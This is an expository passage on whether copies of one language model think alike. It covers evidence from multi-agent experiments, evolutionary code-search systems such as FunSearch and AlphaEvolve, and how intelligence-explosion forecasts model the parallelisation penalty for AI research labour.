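Yubin Kim and colleagues titled a 2026 paper *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The experiments described here partly support that idea. On Formal Logic, GPT-4.1-mini did better than the small open models, but adding agents lowered its accuracy. With different personas, its accuracy in debate fell from 50.8 per cent with two agents to 42.9 per cent with sixteen. In the October experiment, by contrast, a summarizer gained more from strong partners than from weak ones. That team gained because the partners were better than the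 summarizer, which would not be the case if a laboratory added outside models to its own best one.

Gaps between current models can also be large. On MultiHopRAG, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95 per cent of questions correctly and Sonnet 5.5 only 72 per cent. Even if Sonnet were right on every question that Gemini missed, a picker would have to choose the right answer in at least 85 per cent of their disagreements for the pair to beat Gemini alone. The ranking could differ on other work, and a model that is weaker on average may still be better in a particular speciality.

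A laboratory can also mix its best model with its own older or smaller ones. These may be nearly as useful in the mix as outside models of the same ability, since Chen found that models from one family share only slightly more errors than models from different families. They would be most useful on problems with a reliable check, where a weak model's failures waste only computing power and an occasional unusual success is worth keeping. On questions of judgement without such a check, the laboratory would usually do better to rely on its best model unless the others are nearly as good.

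## Can evolutionary search keep ideas diverse when one model writes them all?

A laboratory with only one good model can use search software that stores a range of different solutions and prompts copies of the model to improve each one, rather than building only on the best so far. All the proposals still come from the same weights, but the copies start from different solutions.

### Keeping the best of each kind

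Evolutionary algorithms repeatedly change existing solutions and choose which results to build on. Most choose the highest-scoring ones. Mouret and Clune (2015) point out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that this fails when the route to the best solution passes through worse ones.

Novelty search avoids the problem by ignoring the score while it searches. The user chooses a measure of how differently two solutions behave, and the algorithm builds on the solutions that behave least like earlier ones. It stops when one of them solves the task. In a maze, for example, a search that rewards robots for getting closer to the exit can get stuck in a dead end right beside it. Novelty search rewards reaching new places, which favours robots that leave the dead end. It works less well when very many behaviours are possible.

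MAP-Elites uses the score as well. It is a form of quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution of each different kind, not only the best overall. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random solutions in their cells and then repeats four steps:

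1. Pick a filled cell at random.
2. Make a changed copy of its solution, or combine it with a solution from another cell.
3. Measure the new solution's score and features.
4. Put it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The grid has three cells, for layouts in rows, layouts in rings and mixed layouts. The first row layout scores 2.4 and the first ring layout 2.2. A search that keeps only the best layout drops the rings, improves the rows to 2.5 and gets stuck. MAP-Elites keeps the ring layout because it is the best of its kind. Later it returns to that layout and moves some circles into the corners, producing a mixed layout that scores 2.6.

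### FunSearch and its islands

Traditional evolutionary algorithms make random changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that had a language model propose the changes instead. FunSearch searched for short programs that construct large mathematical objects. Each prompt contained two earlier programs, and the model wrote a new one. FunSearch then ran it, scored it and stored it if it worked.

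FunSearch divided its programs among islands, which are populations that evolve independently. It periodically emptied the lowest-scoring islands and restarted them with better programs from other islands. A successful idea could therefore spread, but it could not take over every island at once.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to find out which mattered, using a problem where the largest possible set has 3,003 members. They ran each version five times, with about two million programs or more per run.

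| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt | 1 of 5 |
| Single island | 0 of 5 |
| Same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs each, two successes against none could easily be luck, so the average size of the sets is more informative. The full system had the highest average, but the single island also found large sets. Using the same starting prompt every time lowered the average much more. The evidence is therefore stronger for building on earlier programs than for keeping them on separate islands. The language model's knowledge was also essential. A version that made random changes never came within 240 members of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs.

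Separate runs could still be biased toward the same kind of solution. On a smaller version of the problem, three of five runs found a full set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1 per cent of full sets are symmetric. This bias may come from the format as much as from the model, because symmetric objects are easier to describe in a short program than irregular ones. The bias was useful here, since the researchers solved the larger problem by searching only for symmetric sets, but it would have been a handicap if the best sets had been irregular.

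### AlphaEvolve and its database

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The new system can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. At each step, the software draws one program to improve and several others as inspiration from a database. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, and a model proposes edits. The software then tests the edited program and adds it to the database, which combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island-based evolution. Copies of the model therefore receive different contexts, drawn from the whole history of the search.

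AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old. The program that produced its matrix results needed 15 rounds of changes.

Storing the intermediate steps can make a discovery much more likely. Suppose a discovery needs two changes in order, and a copy has a 1 in 50 chance of proposing each one when it comes next. If every copy starts from scratch, only one attempt in 2,500 makes both changes, so 200 attempts have about an 8 per cent chance of success. If the search instead uses 100 attempts to look for the first change, stores the result and uses 100 more to look for the second, the chance is about 75 per cent. A search that keeps only the best program gains just as much if the first change raises the score. An archive helps when the first change lowers the score, because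 it can keep a program that the other search would discard.

AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to make occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues found that it did worse with a single small model, but this also removed the stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show that variety between models helped. AlphaEvolve also did worse when every proposal started from the same initial program. The researchers did not test it without its islands or its grid.

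They also found that optimizing for several measures often improved the score on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so the model sees more varied examples.

### Choosing which model writes next

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents an open-source system designed to need far fewer proposals. It beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles after about 150 programs. Like AlphaEvolve, it uses islands and an archive, and it more often builds on high-scoring programs that have not yet led to many others.

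ShinkaEvolve also filters out repetitive programs before testing them. It computes an embedding of each new program and compares it with the embeddings of programs on the same island. If any cosine similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different.

The system learns which of several models to use. It favours models whose earlier proposals earned high rewards, but still tries the others from time to time. Before rescaling, the reward for a proposal is

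e<sup>max(r − b, 0)</sup> − 1,

where r is the new program's score and b is the score of the program it came from or of the initial program, whichever is higher. A change that makes things worse earns nothing. An improvement of 0.1 earns 0.105 and an improvement of 1 earns 1.72, about 16 times as much. A model that usually fails but occasionally makes a large advance can therefore stay in use.

Lange and colleagues tested these parts on circle packing but published the results as curves, without exact numbers. Filtering out near-copies by embedding helped a lot, and the extra check by a language model added little. Always building on the best program worked well at first but soon stalled. The benefit of learning which model to use is less clear, because they call the improvement over a fixed mixture significant in the text but slight in a caption. The single-model comparison used GPT-5-nano,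 a small model, so some of the gain from mixing models may come from including stronger ones.

### Removing islands and archives

Later experiments mostly support keeping several lines of work, but not any particular number of islands. *AdaEvolve* (2026) compared two islands with five. Two did better on circle packing (2.619 against 2.589) but worse on a signal-processing problem (0.551 against 0.609), though the second difference is small compared with the variation between runs. More islands protect more ideas, but each island gets fewer attempts. In that system, removing the written advice that the model receives when progress stalls did more harm than any other change.

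*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a simple baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result with 26 circles. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. The MAP-Elites grid and the routes programs took between islands were among the parts that mattered.

*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to write new input variables for prediction programs, and evolved them in separate populations called islands. Merging the islands into one population did more damage than any other change, because the search settled on a few dominant kinds of variable.

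*LEMCA* (2026) offers the clearest comparison with greedy search. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to design controllers for a navigation task, and every version of the search had the same model, task and starting designs. The greedy versions, which kept refining the best or latest design, settled early on mediocre designs, as did a single long conversation. The version that kept a population of designs for the model to combine moved past such designs. Removing the written log of earlier designs did not hurt the population version, and in the greedy versions the log sometimes tied the search to poor early choices.

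Islands do not guarantee variety, however. *TIDE* (2026) measured the similarity of code on different islands and found that some islands converged on similar structures while others stayed distinct. If one model tends strongly toward a certain solution, it can produce that solution on several islands independently.

### Simple sampling at the same cost

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether these mechanisms are necessary, using two baselines without islands, a grid or a novelty filter. The first sends the same prompt to a model many times and keeps the best program. The second works in rounds, and each new prompt includes a few programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. The table shows how often each baseline did at least as well as a more elaborate system with the same budget.

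| Problems and budget | Elaborate system | Same prompt repeated | Earlier programs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematics problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten programming contests, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Two of the mathematics results in each column are ties. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematics problem, and it divided its budget among three Gemini 2.5 models while the baselines used only the strongest. The experiment therefore compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. But it shows that independent copies with identical prompts can compete with a system designed to keep ideas diverse.

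The second baseline also preserves some variety, because it picks earlier programs at random instead of by score. A weaker but different program can therefore influence the next round. Its results count more against complicated machinery than against keeping different solutions. Greedy refinement can also be enough, as in the controlled *FML-bench* study, where an agent that kept every improvement was one of the two best.

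### How much of the change is new?

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The share rose during 118 of the runs. Some of the repeated lines may be routine code that many programs need, but the pattern suggests that the models often return to ideas the search has already dropped.

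The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were 1.55 times those of other edits. To see how much the adjustments contributed, the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned their settings with an ordinary optimization method. After 24 trials each, 13 of them matched or beat the final result of their own run. Tuning raised one program's score to 0.886, while its full run had reached 0.521. An archive may therefore hold many programs that differ only in details that ordinary tuning could adjust with less computation.

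Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76 per cent of the original score. Progress therefore depended more on the context the search had built up than on one lucky sample.

### What the archive cannot supply

All these systems need an automatic score. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, and according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users supply working code and measures of success. Finding a good measure can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade qualities such as simplicity, but if copies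 of one model both proposed and graded research ideas, the ideas that survived would be those that fit the copies' shared preferences.

An automatic score can also mislead. When Pelleriti and colleagues checked contest programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems: their programs suited the visible tests but not the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better score on the visible tests.

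Someone must also decide which differences count. *CUCo* (2026), which optimizes communication between processors, defines its grid by technical choices such as where to place an operation and how to signal that it has finished. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example features. These are easy to measure, but a long program and a short one can contain the same idea. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) argues that the best solutions in different cells often have much in common. A full grid therefore doesn't prove that its solutions rest on different ideas.

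The search also cannot use a change that the model never proposes. Lange and colleagues noticed that ShinkaEvolve often stayed close to its starting solution. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested adding research from outside the model. On a molecular prediction task, evolution from the model's own knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, while evolution with literature research raised it to 0.815. On a circle-packing task, the best score rose from 2.735 to 2.981.

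Sometimes the useful change is one the system isn't allowed to make. On one of Gideoni's mathematics problems, where lower values are better, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521, barely below the earlier record of 0.3523. The researchers then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

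## How do forecasts of an intelligence explosion account for copies that think alike?

In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do research even faster. I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. Most of the recent forecasts treat AI research as an industry that turns labour and computing power into progress. They don't simulate individual research projects, where two copies might pick the same method or miss the same mistake. In these forecasts, each extra worker adds less than the one before, but the reduction is the same whether or not the workers think alike.

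### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the usual approach to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement in A = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>.

In forecasts of AI progress, A is usually the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The higher β is, the more quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. Forecasters normally set it below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

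If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in labour makes progress only a thousand times as fast, because the square root of a million is a thousand. If λ is 0.6, progress is about 4,000 times as fast, and if it is 0.4, about 250 times.

Once AI systems do all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers. The amount of AI labour is then C × A, where C is the computing power available to run copies. Putting this into the equation gives a percentage growth rate proportional to

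C<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

Progress accelerates even with fixed computing power if λ is greater than β, because each improvement then lets enough extra copies run to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Progress slows down if λ is smaller than β. Forecasters often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the number of AI workers grows even if each one's intelligence stays the same. The extra workers in the equation are therefore copies, and how much they add depends partly on how alike they are.

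### A penalty estimated from people

The evidence about λ is weak and comes from human research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that growth records can't easily separate λ from β. When growth is steady, technology improves at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 1.25 per cent, the ratio is about 0.31. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 would fit these figures, as would a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6.

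This ambiguity matters little while the kind of worker stays the same, because whether progress accelerates depends only on the ratio. It matters more when copies replace people. β describes how quickly good ideas run out, and λ describes how well the workers search for them together. If copies duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ falls while β stays roughly the same, so r falls in proportion to λ. A value of r estimated from human research would then be too high for copies, unless they had other advantages.

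Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), based on historical data from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. For similarity between copies to remove this acceleration entirely, λ would have to be between 17 and 47 per cent lower for copies than for people, but nobody has measured the actual difference.

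Some evidence supports a discount when researchers pool predictions. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that averaging improved human researchers' predictions more than language models' predictions, partly because the people's predictions and errors were more varied. The difference remained when the groups were the same size. But similarity does particular harm when predictions are pooled, so the result is a poor guide to how much thinking alike hurts copies working on separate tasks.

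λ also covers losses that have nothing to do with sameness. Some research steps must wait for earlier ones, and a team of very different minds would have to wait too. One participant in an online discussion of these forecasts was more concerned about duplication, and suggested that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times.

A single λ may also be wrong for very large workforces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the point that a laboratory can first give extra workers the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further expansion helps less. Another participant in the online discussion tested a λ of 0.4 by comparing numbers with speed. The participant found it reasonable that 1,000 researchers would be equivalent to 100 working 2.5 times as fast, but implausible that they would be equivalent to one working 16 times as fast. A λ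 of 0.4 implies both, so one value may not suit both small and large teams. A λ estimated from thousands of people could therefore be too high for millions of copies, even if the copies were as varied as the people.

### What the forecasts assume

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses the number of human researchers as a measure of research effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster than this effort has grown, which suggests that fully automated research would accelerate. This finding applies to AI only if an extra copy contributes as another human researcher would.

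Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets λ at 0.6, with a footnote saying that its authors know of no good evidence for the value. Labour and computing power for experiments each have an exponent of 0.5 within total research effort, so the combined exponent on parallel labour is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The equations have no separate term for how alike the workers are.

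One of Forethought's examples shows where such a term would matter. Suppose AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies multiply the rate of progress by 2.8 (30<sup>0.3</sup>) and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5 (30<sup>0.5</sup>), for a total factor of 15. If the 30 copies were so alike that they were worth only ten different researchers, the total would fall to about 11. If they were worth only one, it would still be 5.5, because similarity between copies doesn't affect how fast each one thinks.

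A small discount could matter more for what happens afterwards. Forethought's median value of r is 1.2. If λ were 0.5 for copies instead of 0.6, r would fall to 1, and progress would no longer accelerate. But Forethought considers values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, so its uncertainty is much larger than this change. In its probability distribution, r has a 58 per cent chance of starting above 1, and reducing every value by a sixth would lower that chance to 50 per cent.

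Adding this discount to Forethought's simulation would require lowering both r and the penalty for parallel labour, because the simulation samples them independently. Lowering only the penalty would change how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which one happens.

Other models count copies in much the same way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes an AI that can perfectly substitute for human AI researchers and adds the number of copies to the amount of human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also adds the two kinds of labour together and applies one λ to the total.

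The AI Futures Model, which the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario published in December 2025, separates coding from research taste. It uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding labour, so quadrupling the labour only doubles the effective amount. It then combines this effective labour with computing power for experiments and multiplies by the laboratory's average research taste. As AI systems improve, they replace the people whose taste is worse than theirs, which raises the average.

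An average does not measure variety, so ten copies with the same taste score the same as ten equally good researchers who prefer different experiments, although the varied group would probably try more of the promising ones. This omission could matter more than the value of λ, because the model's fastest takeoffs (the growth in capabilities once AI can automate research) usually depend on improving taste. Extra coding labour matters less as the laboratory runs short of computing power for experiments.

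In an online exchange, a reader suggested that AI systems might coordinate better than people and so have a smaller parallelisation penalty. One of the model's authors agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have different penalties, and added that the model doesn't really represent how human and AI taste might complement each other. A discount for the copies' lack of diversity would make the AI penalty larger, contrary to the reader's suggestion.

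A forecast's sensitivity to λ also depends on what it predicts. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* describes the effect of lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. The change delayed full automation by about five years with his best-guess settings and two years with more aggressive ones. These delays are small for such a large change, since at a λ of 0.1 a millionfold increase in labour makes progress only four times as fast. But the forecast covers the period before full automation, when growth in computing power also drives progress, and λ matters more once copies supply all the labour.

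*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a way to avoid estimating λ from human research. By its rough calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if its research were 15 per cent more productive with Claude Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7. Measuring the laboratory's actual output would already include the losses from copies thinking alike at its present size. However, people still choose much of the work, and they may supply variety that a fully automated laboratory would lack.

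### Adding a diversity discount

One discount can't describe every kind of research work. Suppose, for illustration, that a million copies have an error correlation (ρ) of 0.01. If they all judge the same question and the laboratory averages their answers, they are worth about 100 independent judgements, according to the formula for the effective number of copies. As in the earlier example, 30,000 copies would be worth almost as much. But if each copy carries out a separate, predefined task, the laboratory gets a million finished tasks and loses nothing to correlation. In a search for the best proposal, if the quality of the copies' proposals had the same correlation, the best one's expected advantage over an average one would be 99.5 per cent of what it would be without correlation.

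A forecaster could add a discount in at least three ways:

- Count each copy as a fixed fraction of a worker, as would be appropriate if half of all the work were duplicated whatever the size of the workforce.
- Use a lower λ for copies, so that duplication becomes a bigger problem as the workforce grows.
- Set a ceiling on effective labour, as the formula for averaged judgements does.

The choice can determine whether progress speeds up. Suppose AI does all the research with fixed computing power, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. The table shows percentage growth rates as multiples of the initial undiscounted rate. It compares the start with the point when software is a thousand times as efficient, so a thousand times as many copies can run.

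| Discount | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate with 1,000 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Each copy counts as half a worker | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| λ is 0.35 for copies | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Effective labour stops at ten times its initial level | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Counting each copy as half a worker slows progress by the same proportion throughout, but growth still doubles. With a lower λ, growth gradually slows, because the extra copies no longer make up for improvements getting harder to find. With the ceiling, growth speeds up by about a quarter until labour reaches ten times its initial level. After that, further copies add nothing, while improvements keep getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in this kind of model, a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. The same applies to a workforce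 whose effective size has stopped growing, even if the laboratory keeps starting new copies.

The ceiling in the table is an extreme assumption, because it applies to all research, including separate tasks where copies thinking alike does little harm. Progress in other industries could also make up for a loss in software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how advances in one field help research in others and how higher output funds more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in the equations.

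### A ceiling that can rise

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a laboratory can use only so much research labour at one time. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the limit by letting them test more changes at once.

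Trammell calls tools of this kind parallelisation technology. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs such as labour or the technology for dividing, coordinating and recombining the work. He distinguishes three cases:

1. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
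3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The simpler equation can produce similar outcomes, though it measures technology differently from Trammell's model. In the earlier example, suppose the ceiling on effective labour starts at the initial level and rises with software efficiency, A. If the ceiling rises in proportion to A, the growth rate doubles by the time software is a thousand times as efficient, just as it does without a discount. If it rises in proportion to A<sup>0.9</sup>, the growth rate reaches only 1.41 times its initial value, and if it rises in proportion to A<sup>0.8</sup>, the growth rate stays constant. A fairly small difference in how fast the ceiling rises can therefore determine whether progress accelerates.

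Similarity between copies is only one of the reasons for Trammell's ceiling. Some training runs and experiments take a long time no matter how many copies there are, and Ord argues that growth could approach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each self-improvement cycle approached zero. But Trammell writes that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can produce plans that don't repeat each other. By that standard, the short directions that kept nine copies of Claude on different approaches in the April 2026 experiment were a simple form of parallelisation technology.

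Trammell also writes that AI copies are now much less cognitively diverse than a human team of the same size, and calls this "a severe limitation". But he expects it to be temporary, because developers can change neural networks far more easily than anyone can change a brain. He thinks AI teams should eventually become more diverse than human ones, given enough investment in fine-tuning and in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning as it works.

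### Advantages that could offset sameness

A laboratory can copy its best researcher, while a company that hires people has to accept a range of ability. Under the AI Futures Model's assumptions, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of the median researcher, and the average across the distribution is about 1.1 times the median. A workforce of copies of that top researcher would have about 3.4 times the average taste of a human workforce. Since the model multiplies research effort by taste, thinking alike would have to waste about 70 per cent of the copies' effort to cancel this advantage.

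The exchange about Ava includes a similar argument, but that argument is weaker when a laboratory can use several excellent models. A model with high average ability also can't solve a problem that lies in its blind spot.

Copies should also be easier to coordinate. Trammell notes that they can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Forethought suggests that they might exchange internal signals instead of using language, and guesses that better coordination could be worth a factor of 3 to 10. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when machines replace people. If this multiplied effective labour by a constant, it would speed up research but leave r unchanged. If it also let larger teams work together without extra losses, λ could be higher for copies than for people, even if copies duplicated more ideas. But some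 of the sharing that makes coordination easy may also make copies think more alike, as with shared notes.

Specialisation that takes little effort is the best answer to the worry about sameness, if it works. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that AI communities can have the benefits of diversity without the difficulties it usually brings for people, because parallel agents can easily pursue an alternative approach that would take people years. The argument is most convincing for software experiments that a computer can check quickly. Testing an unusual idea with a long training run still uses computing power that the laboratory could have used for another experiment. Making models less alike without weakening them, a problem that Goel and colleagues described, also remains unsolved.

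### How to measure the discount

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much each group achieves in a fixed period and find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder. They could then test whether better tools raise that size. Fixing the period would help separate the effect of adding agents from the growing difficulty of finding improvements over time. In the underlying paper, he also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training to learn which ones researchers could have discovered at the same time and which depended on earlier discoveries.

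The experiment would need a comparison group to measure the effect of sameness, since a team of copies might level off only because the remaining steps had to happen in order. Researchers could run mixed teams of the same sizes, built from models that perform about equally well alone. Suppose 100 copies of one model achieved as much as a mixed team of 40. If 1,000 copies then matched a mixed team of 400, each copy would be worth 0.4 of a mixed-team member at both sizes. If they matched only 150, the loss would be growing with team size, as it does with a lower λ. If they matched only 45, the copies would be close to a ceiling.

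Such a test would still leave out an important part of research taste. The NanoGPT problem has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so the copies would not have to decide which problem was worth solving.
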